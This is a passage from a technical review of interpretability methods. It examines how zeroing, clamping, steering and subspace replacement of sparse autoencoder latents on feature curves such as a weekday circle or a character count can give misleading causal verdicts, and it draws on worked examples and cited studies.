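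A factor of −1 does change the value, but it can replace one day with another when the researcher meant only to suppress the first. On the flat weekday circle, negating an exact Monday moves the activation to the opposite side, midway between Thursday and Friday. If the activation starts midway between Monday and Tuesday, negating both latents produces an exact Friday at the normal radius. If the latents also share a component that marks the word as a day, the factor reverses that too, leaving an activation unlike any natural day.

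This effect, in its simplest form, doesn't explain the results of an arithmetic experiment by Ameisen and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 95 to 36 + 59. Negating the supernode for the final digit 6 changed the answer to 98, and negating the one for the 9 changed it to 91. If the ten digits lay evenly on a plain circle and the factor fully reversed them, 6 would become 1 and 9 would become 4, so both answers should end in 0. The actual answers may differ because the supernodes held only part of the digit or because the model represents digits in a more complicated way. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the particular digits.

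### Where the original value can survive

Zeroing every latent on a curve may still leave some of the original value in the error term. Suppose the latents reconstruct 80% of an exact Monday and the error term holds the other 20%. After the ablation, the remaining vector has radius 0.2 and points exactly towards Monday, because no other day has been added. A later layer that responds mainly to direction could still treat it as Monday. Replacing the latents' contribution with Thursday at strength 0.8 is less vulnerable to this problem, because the leftover Monday turns the result by only about a sixth of a day.

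Transcoder errors can be large in practice. The biggest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. That figure is an average over all MLP outputs, so it doesn't show how much of any one curve is in the error.

The value can also bypass the MLPs. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads build the curve of character counts, and that the summed outputs of 11 heads in the first two layers predict the count with an R² of 0.97. Zeroing an MLP latent would not remove what those heads wrote. For this prompt, Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder trained on the activation itself, which avoids this problem.

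A test can also miss an effect if it holds attention patterns fixed. The model compares the count with the line width through where an attention head attends, so a test that changes the count but keeps the old attention pattern misses the main route by which the count affects the answer. Ameisen and colleagues list as a major limitation that their graphs leave out how attention patterns form. Gurnee and colleagues traced the attention patterns back to latents as well, which is how they found the pairs of counts and widths.

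### Ablating whole circuits of latents

Circuits made of latents have a related problem when researchers combine many prompts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the same parts recur across examples of a task (consistency) and whether removing them harms that task more than others (specificity). Most of their experiments test attention heads, whole MLPs and individual neurons in five models, but they repeated the tests with sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B.

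They used a dictionary of about 16,000 latents at each of 26 layers. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much each latent contributed to the answer and kept the top 10% of the latents they scored. The task's circuit consisted of the latents that appeared in at least half of these per-example sets, 226 on average. They then set all of the circuit's latents to zero at once, kept the error term at its original value, and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they zeroed a random set of the same size.

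Consistency was measured by "reuse", the average share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity was the accuracy lost when the task's own circuit was zeroed, minus the average accuracy lost when the circuits of the other five tasks were zeroed.

| Unit in Gemma-2-2B | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latents | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |
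| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |

Latent circuits were specific but inconsistent, much like neuron circuits, although they were about a tenth of the size. Reuse varied from 2–5% on logic and science questions to 41% on addition. Zeroing the addition circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition. On three other tasks it removed 55–72%, while zeroing another task's circuit removed 26–31%.

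Tiling could produce low reuse even if the model handled every example in the same way. Suppose the task is weekday arithmetic, each day has its own latent, and the seven days are equally common. Each day latent would be active on about one example in seven, so none could meet the requirement of appearing in half of them. The task's circuit would keep latents for "this is a question about days" but drop the day latents that make up the circle, so zeroing that circuit would not test the circle.

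Li and Subramani report a result that follows this pattern, although it involves names rather than a curve. The model reads a sentence with two names, one of them repeated, and has to supply the other. Zeroing the 256 latents shared across examples left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each example's own top 10% of latents cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000. They conclude that the shared latents encode the sentence template, and that different latents pick out the name in different examples.

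They didn't test curves, so we can't tell how much tiling contributes to the low reuse in their tasks. When they rechecked three tasks with larger dictionaries of about 65,000 latents per layer, reuse stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition. This is some evidence that ever finer splitting isn't the main cause of the low reuse.

The dictionaries left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22, and the procedure held all of this error fixed. So when zeroing a latent circuit has little effect, the original information may have survived outside the latents.

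### One latent, several latents or the curve

Recent papers differ on how many latents to test at once. The main analyses in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) set one latent at a time to zero or to its average and keep the error term. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, avoids ablation because, in a preliminary check, removing one latent rarely changed the behaviour linked to it. It instead steers along the latent's direction, on the grounds that adding a signal works even when other latents carry the same behaviour. Steering is reasonable for redundant latents, but on a curve it can produce a third value, as it did on the weekday circle. Li and Subramani also cite Arora and colleagues (2026), who found that neuron circuits can be as sparse as latent circuits. That finding might lead some researchers to do without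 a dictionary.

A limited search found no experiment that applies single-latent, group and on-curve interventions to the same circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) comes close to comparing the first two, in a diffusion model that generates images. It uses an attribution graph to choose five latents for a concept and five for its context. Steering the concept set turned a bat into a ball, steering the context set left a plain wooden stick, and steering both removed every trace of bats and baseball. Choosing latents by their activity on the concept's words would have missed the context set. These tests steer sets of latents and don't move an activation along a curve.

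The line-break circuit would suit a full comparison because researchers already know both its latents and its curve. Gurnee and colleagues tested it by removing or replacing the count as a whole, and report no test of a single count latent. Researchers could zero the two latents active on "called" separately, then together, and then move the count along its curve. Comparing the results would show how often the single-latent tests lead to the wrong conclusion.

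Single-latent tests still have advantages. They take little effort, because the *circuit-tracer* library, which Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), lets a researcher set any latent to any value and watch the output. They also don't need a labelled concept. Moving an activation along a curve requires examples of each value and a fitted curve, so it doesn't help with a latent whose meaning is still unknown.

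They are also adequate where one latent carries one value and no other active latent overlaps with it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) offers some support from a driving model. The researchers edited an image to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and selected the latents that responded most. Amplifying them one at a time tended to change the braking in the expected direction. A positive result like this is easier to trust than a negative one. Before dismissing a latent that seems to have no effect, a researcher should check whether another active latent covers a neighbouring value and, if one does, repeat the test with both set to zero.

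## When an unnatural activation gives a wrong verdict

Clamping or zeroing a latent on a feature curve often puts the activation somewhere no real input would put it. The test can still be sound, because the later layers may respond as they would to a natural activation. It gives a wrong verdict when they respond in a way that never happens on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) analyse both cases in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

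They start from the support of the natural activations, which is the set of all vectors that real inputs can produce at a given layer. Call it S, and let S_K be the part that inputs of class K produce, where a class might be "the day is Thursday". If a researcher intends an intervention to produce class K, the resulting activation ĥ is divergent when

ĥ ∉ S_K

Under this definition, whether an activation counts as divergent depends on what the researcher intended. On the twelve-month circle described earlier, clamping the May latent on a January activation gives exactly the March activation. March is a natural state, but it counts as divergent here because the researcher wanted May. An ablation has no intended class, so it is more useful to ask whether ĥ lies outside S altogether. Nobody can list S for a real model, so researchers have to estimate it from a sample.

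### Displacements that do no harm

The simplest harmless case is a displacement that the next layer's weights cancel. If the layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and the displacement v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. In slides for a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues use a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) and the displacement (1, 1). The displacement changes the two products in each row by equal and opposite amounts, so the output stays the same. A claim about what one weight contributes could still be wrong, because each product changes.

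The same idea extends to the rest of the network. Let ψ(x) be the model's output when the activation is x. A displacement v belongs to the "behavioural null-space" if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in a chosen set of activations. Adding such a displacement to those activations doesn't undermine claims about the output, but it may still change activations in the layers in between.

Some combinations that never occur naturally are harmless. Suppose one coordinate is always 1 on short inputs and 3 on long ones, and later layers use only its sign. Copying the 1 into a long input creates a new combination, but the sign is still positive, so the output doesn't change. Similarly, if every later layer used only the angle of the weekday circle, an activation with the wrong radius wouldn't change the output.

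Grant and colleagues stress that whether an unnatural activation is harmful depends on the claim being made. An unnatural activation that makes the model answer "Saturday" is good enough for controlling the answer, but not for explaining how the model normally arrives at it.

### A hidden pathway in a small network

A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but becomes active and affects the output under an intervention. Grant and colleagues construct one in a network that takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and feeds them to three units:

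unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. To turn a B into an A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This is a common form of linear steering.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
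| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two As: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

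Steering turns both Bs into As, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would report complete success. But the first B becomes an A through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. The second becomes an A through unit 1, which also identifies the first A. Grant and colleagues conclude that the steering crosses the boundary only through the hidden pathway, unit 3, but this is true only of the first B.

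They propose a check that moves each steered activation to the nearest weighted average of the natural As. Both scores then fall to 0, and they take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the original effect. The last row of the table casts doubt on the check, because both steered activations land on the average of the two As, which is outside the support of A and which the network doesn't classify as an A. The check therefore replaces one unnatural activation with another, and it also removes the second B's legitimate route through unit 1. The same problem could affect any method that treats a centroid as a typical member of its class.

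An intervention can also mislead by breaking a natural cancellation. In another of their examples, the decision is the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on real inputs, so only h₃ and h₄ matter. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying just h₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The decision flips as if h₂ carried it. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation on every input is unlikely in practical models. On a tiled curve, though, two neighbouring latents can cancel on a particular input, as the Monday and Tuesday latents did in the previous section.

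### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An intervention can look harmless on every prompt a researcher tries and still alter the model's behaviour elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they add a third class, C, and a number c that comes from the context. The class scores are now

A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B: 0.25

C: unit 3 + c − 1

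and the first class listed wins a tie. For the first B after steering, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network answers A as long as c is at most 0.75, and C above that. On natural activations unit 3 is 0, so C can't win until c exceeds 1.25. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the steered network therefore gives an answer that no natural activation would produce. If c stayed below 0.75 on all the test prompts, the researcher would never find out.

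These examples were constructed, so they show that hidden pathways and dormant changes can occur, but not how often ordinary interventions on language models cause them.

### How far common interventions stray

Swapping coordinates between natural activations can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem for every possible swap.

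They then measured divergence for three methods on language models:

- Adding the difference between two average activations, tested on 100 contexts at four token positions in each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
- Replacing activations with their reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, tested on 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model.
- Boundless DAS, a subspace intervention that learns which directions to swap between two inputs, tested on 1,000 activations.

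Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with other natural activations. All three methods gave larger distances than this baseline. They also tried several other measures, including the distance to the nearest natural activation and to a flat patch fitted through nearby ones.

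The autoencoder test involved no clamping, so encoding and decoding an activation was enough to produce divergence. These measurements compare sets of activations, so a larger distance doesn't show that a particular activation triggered a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues say that the result doesn't invalidate the three methods.

### Training an intervention to stay close

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training the intervention, which they call the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a swap should produce an activation with the day from one prompt and the step from another. They find natural activations that have that day and that step, average them into a target t, and penalise

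½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½cos(ĥ, t)

They add this penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the usual loss for wrong answers. When they applied it to Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, small penalty weights reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing accuracy.

A modified penalty applies only to the directions that carry the variables of interest. It was tested on a small classifier with artificial data made up of ten classes in a two-dimensional grid, plus 16 dimensions of noise. Training for the right answer alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two relevant dimensions, while training with only the new penalty gave 0.007. Accuracy was almost the same, at 99.7% and 99.9% respectively.

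The difference mattered more when Grant and colleagues learned the directions on one set of classes and tested them on another. The penalty then gave higher accuracy, and across 30 training runs the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. Those runs used different losses, so the correlation doesn't prove that the smaller distance caused the improvement. They acknowledge that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The target is an average, which may itself be unnatural, as in the four-number example.

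### Activation plateaus

Many small changes to a language model's activations barely affect its output. If a researcher gradually turns one natural activation into another, the output often stays nearly constant, changes abruptly partway through, and then stays nearly constant again. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus.

Early evidence came from GPT-2 small, where Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, rotated activations in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The next-token probabilities barely changed until about 40° when the starting point was a real activation, but changed right away when it was a random vector with a realistic mean and covariance. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), reported that untrained models lack stable regions, where small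 changes to an activation barely affect the output, and that the boundaries of these regions sharpen with training and model size.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the cause of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They took two prompts that differed only in the last token and moved the early activation at that token from one prompt's value to the other's. The plateaus grew flatter with each layer. Freezing the MLP outputs eliminated the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. At the boundaries, the MLPs' sensitivity (how much their output changes for a tiny change in input) rose sharply. Some pairs of prompts had no plateau at all.

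The size of a plateau also depends on direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested directions such as gender and wealth, and equal mixtures of two such directions, in six language models. If only the size of a displacement mattered after scaling each direction by its sensitivity, a mixture would leave the plateau at the same size as a pure direction. They measure departures from this rule with an exponent p, which is 2 when there is no departure. The average was 2.42 for contrastive directions, which are built from pairs of contrasting prompts, and 2.28 for sparse autoencoder latents, compared with about 2.0 for the controls. At p = 2.42, a mixture must be about 6% larger than a pure direction to leave the plateau. The difference is small, but contrastive directions showed it in all six models.

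If zeroing a latent leaves the activation on the same plateau, the output will hardly change even if the model uses the quantity that the latent represents. This is another source of false negatives, besides overlapping latents.

They also weaken a practical test for harmless divergence that Grant and colleagues suggest. The test fits a flat patch through the natural activations nearest to ĥ, takes the part of ĥ that lies outside the patch, and adds that part to many natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a set tolerance, the divergence counts as harmless. But those natural activations may be well inside a plateau while ĥ is near a boundary, where the same displacement could change the output by more than the tolerance. Comparing the output at ĥ with the output at its nearest point on the patch would be more direct.

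### Does low sensitivity show that an activation is natural?

If natural activations sit on plateaus, low sensitivity may be a sign that an activation is natural. Gupta and colleagues use it this way on the weekday circle. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest only that plateau boundaries may mark where activations leave the training data.

The most direct test so far counts against using sensitivity at a single point to tell natural activations from synthetic ones. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared natural activations from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with three kinds of synthetic activation. One kind had random directions and realistic lengths, another was made by shuffling each coordinate separately among natural activations, and the third was drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the natural mean and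 covariance. Natural activations lay in regions of low sensitivity, but so did the shuffled and Gaussian ones, so sensitivity at the activation itself did not tell them apart.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result from GPT-2 small, where random vectors with a realistic covariance had no plateau. The experiments used different models, and one measured the effect of large rotations on the final output while the other measured local sensitivity across a few layers. Either difference could explain the discrepancy.

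Finlayson and colleagues found two measures that worked better:

- **Growth in length.** Natural activations usually grow moderately longer as they pass through a layer, while shuffled and Gaussian ones often shrink. At the best layer for each model, this separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- **The barrier between two activations.** A path between two natural activations crosses a region of high sensitivity, while two synthetic activations usually share one region of low sensitivity. The height of the barrier gave an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996.

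Both results come from tokens drawn at random from different documents. Finlayson and colleagues expect more complicated results for very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts. Points on a feature curve are closer to that case. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is much more like a natural activation than a Gaussian vector is, so these measures may not detect that it is unnatural. Low sensitivity is therefore weak evidence that a point on a fitted curve is natural. A sharp rise in sensitivity between two known values is better evidence of a boundary, but it still doesn't prove that no real input produces an activation there.

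The synthetic activations also became more natural as they passed through the layers, with their growth in length approaching the usual rate. The model may therefore correct some of the displacement before an activation reaches the part of the circuit under test.

### Crediting the circuit with a hidden pathway's effect

Suppose a researcher clamps the Thursday latent to 3 on the question "what day is two days after Monday?", and the model answers "Saturday". This doesn't establish that later layers read the day from the circle, because the clamp has more than doubled the radius and the answer could come from units that are inactive at any normal radius.

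A common control is to displace the same activation by the same distance in many random directions. If these displacements also produce "Saturday", the clamp's result isn't evidence about the Thursday latent. If they don't, the effect depends on the direction, but a hidden pathway may depend on the direction too.

This control is weak against hidden pathways, as the four-number network shows. Starting from the first B, a displacement as long as the steering vector activates unit 3 only if its cosine with that unit's weights is above 0.58. About 15% of random directions in four dimensions meet this condition. In a 4,096-dimensional activation, the typical cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is about 1/64, so almost no random direction would reach 0.58. The random control would then show no effect even if a hidden pathway had produced the steering result.

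A better control is to record which units are active on real Thursday questions, return any units that are active only after the clamp to their usual values, and repeat the test. In the small network, holding unit 3 at 0 cancels the effect on the first B and leaves the effect on the second B intact, so the control separates the hidden route from the natural one. Grant and colleagues likewise recommend checking for unusual patterns of active units. This check is harder in a language model whose units are rarely at exactly 0, because the researcher has to decide how much activity is unusual. It could also miss a new combination of units that are each at normal values.

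To look for dormant changes, the researcher also has to repeat the intervention in different contexts, though Grant and colleagues admit that nobody can test every context.

### Blaming the circuit for damage from an unnatural input

With ablation, the more likely mistake is to conclude that the circle is necessary when it isn't, since the model may fail only because it can't process an activation at the circle's centre. If random displacements of equal size damage the answer just as much, the ablation gives no particular reason to think that the circle is necessary.

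If the random displacements do less damage than the ablation, the result is harder to interpret, because models are much less sensitive to some directions than to others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the size of the response differed by up to about 70-fold. Directions drawn evenly from the whole space tend to have weak effects, so almost any ablation can look important by comparison.

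The choice of random control has changed one conclusion. Earlier work had found that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders changed a model's predictions far more than random displacements did. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used an improved random baseline, and the errors no longer looked abnormally harmful. Heimersheim also added a correction to the 2024 plateau report, saying that the same baseline problem might largely explain why it found directions towards real activations especially sensitive.

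Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use a stricter control. They pair natural activations at random, average the differences over 30 pairs, and scale the result to the required size. These directions reflect the covariance of natural activations but represent no particular concept. Even with this control, a test can't show that a task needs a feature. On short, unrelated web prompts, displacements along the gender and wealth directions typically changed later activations more than isotropic random ones did. A weekday direction might have a larger effect than a random one just because the model is sensitive to weekdays, whether or not the question involves them. A fairer comparison is to ablate an unrelated feature by the same amount, much as Li and Subramani compared each task's circuit with those of other tasks.

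Two changes of equal size can also differ in how unnatural they are. Zeroing the Monday latent on the simplified circle moves the activation a distance of 1 within the circle's plane. A random displacement of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 0.02 of its length in that plane, so it leaves the day almost unchanged and disturbs everything else slightly. A more informative control would move the activation the same distance within the plane but land back on the circle, 60° away and just past Tuesday. If the model then gives a normal answer for Tuesday, while zeroing produces text that isn't a day, the model probably uses the circle, and at least some of the damage from zeroing probably comes from the unnatural position at the centre.

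## Replacing a whole subspace or a whole group of latents

Many of the misleading tests in the previous sections change one part of a circle and leave the rest at its old value. A researcher can instead change all of the circle's coordinates at once. The four common ways to do this put the activation in different places.

### Four operations

Let the columns of R be an orthonormal basis for the subspace. Then RRᵀx is the part of the activation x that lies in the subspace.

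- Zeroing removes that part: x′ = x − RRᵀx.
- Mean ablation puts an average in its place: x′ = x − RRᵀx + RRᵀμ, where μ is the average activation over a chosen set of inputs.
- Copying puts in the value from another input, whose activation is x_c: x′ = x − RRᵀx + RRᵀx_c.
- Resetting a family of latents gives each one the strength it has at another value of the concept: x′ = x + Σ(tᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ, where the sum runs over the family, zᵢ is a latent's present strength and tᵢ is its strength on, say, a Thursday.

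If the days of the week lie on a circle centred on the origin, zeroing the subspace moves every day to the centre. Mean ablation does the same if the days are equally common. Copying the subspace from a Thursday prompt gives the activation that prompt's angle and radius, so it lands on a naturally occurring Thursday point. Resetting the group of latents puts the activation on the circle if the latents reconstruct the circle exactly. For example, with seven evenly spaced latents, setting the Monday latent to 0 and the Thursday latent to 1 changes Monday to an exact Thursday.

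Zeroing and mean ablation can differ when the ring is not centred on the origin. Suppose the days share a component that marks a word as a day. If R spans only the plane of the ring, and the shared component is at right angles to that plane, both operations give the centre of the ring. If R also includes the shared component, zeroing removes it, while averaging over day words keeps it. Averaging over all text would also remove most of it, because few words are days. The result of mean ablation therefore depends on which inputs are averaged.

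Copying carries over everything the other input has in the subspace, including features unrelated to the day. Resetting changes only what the dictionary attributes to the family, but the family has to be complete. Suppose four parallel latents represent each day, each at strength 0.25, and the researcher has found only three of the four for both Monday and Thursday. Resetting those six to their Thursday values on a Monday input gives a radius of 0.54 and an angle about a quarter of a day short of Thursday, which is still much closer to Thursday than to Monday.

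Bhalla and colleagues find a family of latents using the same statistical model of joint activity that distinguishes capture, shattering and dilution. This method recovered the known shapes in artificial data. Earlier work grouped latents by the similarity of their decoder directions, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this may not be enough. They warn that grouping is unreliable in real models, where many latents respond to a mixture of things, but consider it the best option at present.

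### Zeroing the character count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the character-count subspace of Claude 3.5 Haiku by ablation and substitution. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at the nearest word boundary for line widths from 15 to 150 characters. From this text they computed the 150 layer 2 averages described earlier. The six directions that hold 95% of the variance are the leading principal components of these averages, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most.

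A straight line can fit a twisting curve well enough to rank its points and still miss most of its shape. Here, a linear regression on the activation after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a single direction would have looked adequate by one common standard. But an intervention along that direction would leave the other coordinates at their values for the old count.

For the ablation, they zeroed the count subspace, which is spanned by the leading components at one early layer. As a control, they zeroed random subspaces of the same dimension. They measured how much the model's loss rose, separately for cases where the true next token was a line break and cases where it was not. Loss is higher when the model gives the true next token less probability. Zeroing the count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break.

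The random control is fairly weak because six random directions in an activation with 4,096 entries hold on average about 0.15% of the squared length, so zeroing them removes very little. The split by next token is more convincing. The count subspace is in use on nearly all tokens, so zeroing it also shifts the activation when the next token is an ordinary word. If the later layers failed simply because they couldn't process an activation without a count, predictions of ordinary words should have got worse too.

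However, zeroing can't show that the model reads a particular count from the curve, because it removes both the count and the model's confidence in it.

### Substituting another count

To change the count without removing it, Gurnee and colleagues returned to the "aluminum" prompt, where the count at "called" is 42. They subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count c:

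x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They tried a range of values for c, once with the full averages and once with only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace. Changing the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than the ablation because the activation ends up near the curve, at a count that occurs in real text.

The formula differs slightly from copying because it preserves the difference between this activation and the average for its count, and that difference keeps its direction when the count changes. On the weekday circle, suppose a Monday activation has radius 1.2 instead of the average 1. Subtracting the average Monday and adding the average Thursday leaves an extra 0.2 in the Monday direction. The result has radius 0.82, which is weaker than the average Thursday, and its angle is off by only about a tenth of a day. However, averaging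 over many contexts has the advantage of removing most features unrelated to the count.

They repeated both tests on a later step of the circuit, where the model represents how many characters remain in the line. Two components capture 92% of the variance there. As before, zeroing them had a large effect only before line breaks, and substituting a different average at the last token changed the prediction. The completion "aluminum." needs ten characters, so if the model uses this subspace as claimed, it should favour a line break when fewer than ten remain. This threshold makes the substitution a much stricter test than checking only whether the output changes.

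### Keeping neighbouring tokens consistent

The prompt ends with "also called", and Gurnee and colleagues changed the character count at both words. They always set the count at "also" six lower than the count at "called". Their attribution graph had count latents with outgoing edges on both tokens, so later layers could get the count from either.

Suppose they had set the character count to 70 at "called" but left it at about 36 at "also". Each activation would be natural on its own, but together they would imply that "called" is 34 characters long. Some later attention heads would receive the new count and others the old one. If the prediction then barely changed, a researcher might conclude that the subspace matters little, when the old count was still available at "also".

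When a circuit reads several tokens, their activations have to be ones that could occur together in a real prompt. Copying from a real prompt at only one position doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a weekday question mentions Monday twice, the researcher would have to change both mentions to Thursday.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give an example of how much information can remain outside the replaced activation. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on pairs of movie reviews that differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. Copying the entire activation at either word alone in layer 2 moved the answer only about half as far as copying the whole layer, because the other word still affected the answer.

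The edit to "also" doesn't remove every inconsistency, since the words before it keep their old counts. Gurnee and colleagues don't report a version that leaves "also" unchanged, so we can't tell how much the second edit contributed. They made the substitution at three adjacent layers, which probably helps for a similar reason. Attention heads in layer 1 refine the count from layer 0, so if only one layer were changed, the next could partly undo the change.

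### Other ordered quantities, and the same subspace during training

Two ICML 2026 papers test similar subspaces in other settings. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, by Bassi and Tomar, studies bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. When the model could compute the quantity locally from token identity, the representations were one-dimensional curves tiled by latents. They were higher-dimensional or incoherent when the task required combining information across positions or extracting it from meaning.

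Activation patching nevertheless supported a causal role for the subspaces in every setting. A successful subspace replacement is therefore not evidence that the values lie on a curve, and it does not show how the model uses them. For indentation, patching worked in all three models, although the rotation by attention heads was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models.

Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, followed a small model as it learned to predict line breaks at a fixed line width. Early in training, ablating the character-count subspace had no effect. As the curve formed and approached its final shape, the same ablation raised the loss and suppressed line breaks more and more. The curve appeared around when the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

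This timing supports the view that the model needs the count, and the comparison would be hard to make with only a finished model. But early in training the subspace may contain little to remove, so the ablation may displace the activation less. Matching the size of the displacement at each stage would separate the two explanations.

### Removing a learned group in Mistral 7B

Researchers can also find a subspace without averaging over known values. Dalili and Mahdavi train a Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder, which uses groups of directions as its units instead of single directions. Training limits the number of active groups, but the coordinates within an active group can vary freely. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they used 4,096 groups of eight directions each, with about ten groups active per token.

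They chose the group whose overall strength best distinguished month names from other words, and chose a group for weekdays the same way. The 192 month prompts and 112 weekday prompts each named a month or day and then repeated the sentence up to that name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". At the first mention of the name, they removed the activation's entire component in the group's eight-dimensional span, using the zeroing formula on a rescaled version of the activation. They then measured the total probability that the next token was any of the twelve month names, or any of the seven weekday names.

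| Intervention | Probability of month names | Probability of weekday names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Remove the selected group | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Remove the next-best group for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Remove the other concept's group | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Remove a random eight-dimensional subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Subtract a random vector of the same size as the removed part | 86.2% | 89.7% |

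Removing the selected group roughly halved both probabilities, while every control changed them by less than two percentage points. The last control matches the size of the displacement, and the control that removes the other concept's group uses a meaningful subspace, but no control does both. The weekday group may be barely active on a month name, in which case removing it hardly moves the activation.

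Removing the group still left probabilities of 41–45%. When Dalili and Mahdavi instead replaced the name with an unrelated noun, the probabilities were 5.6% for months and 5.0% for weekdays. Removing the group therefore accounts for a little over half of the drop caused by replacing the name. The rest may depend on information elsewhere in the activation, or on attention heads that read the name before layer 8.

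They also ran the test in reverse, averaging the group's contribution over month or weekday names and adding the result to the activation of an unrelated noun. At twice their usual size, the month vector raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%, and the weekday vector raised that of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. With vectors of the same length from the control groups or in random directions, the probability reached at most 11.3%. The month vector raised the probability of month names to 56.8% even in sentences written for weekdays, so the effect did not depend on the sentence.

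Neither test shows that the model uses the circle. The outcome measure sums over all the names in a family, so an intervention that turned every Monday into a Thursday would leave it unchanged. The added vector is an average over the names, so their positions around a ring would largely cancel and leave the part they share. The results are consistent with the group indicating that a weekday belongs in that position, whether or not it also helps determine which day. To test whether the model uses the circle, a researcher would have to replace the group's coordinates with those from another day and check which day the model repeats.

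Dalili and Mahdavi didn't compare any of this with zeroing or clamping single latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Their experiment shows that a whole group can have a large and fairly specific effect, but not that it works better than one latent.

### Other features in the same subspace

One objection to all of these tests is that the subspace may also carry other features. Reusing directions would let a model represent more features than giving each one its own dimensions. For example, if a thousand curves each needed six dimensions of their own, they would take up 6,000 dimensions, and Mistral 7B has only 4,096.

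Suppose another feature is active at strength 2 and its direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the plane of the weekday circle. Zeroing the plane also removes a component of that feature with length 0.6, which is more than half the radius of the circle. If the answer changes, the researcher may attribute the change to losing the day when it came from damaging the other feature.

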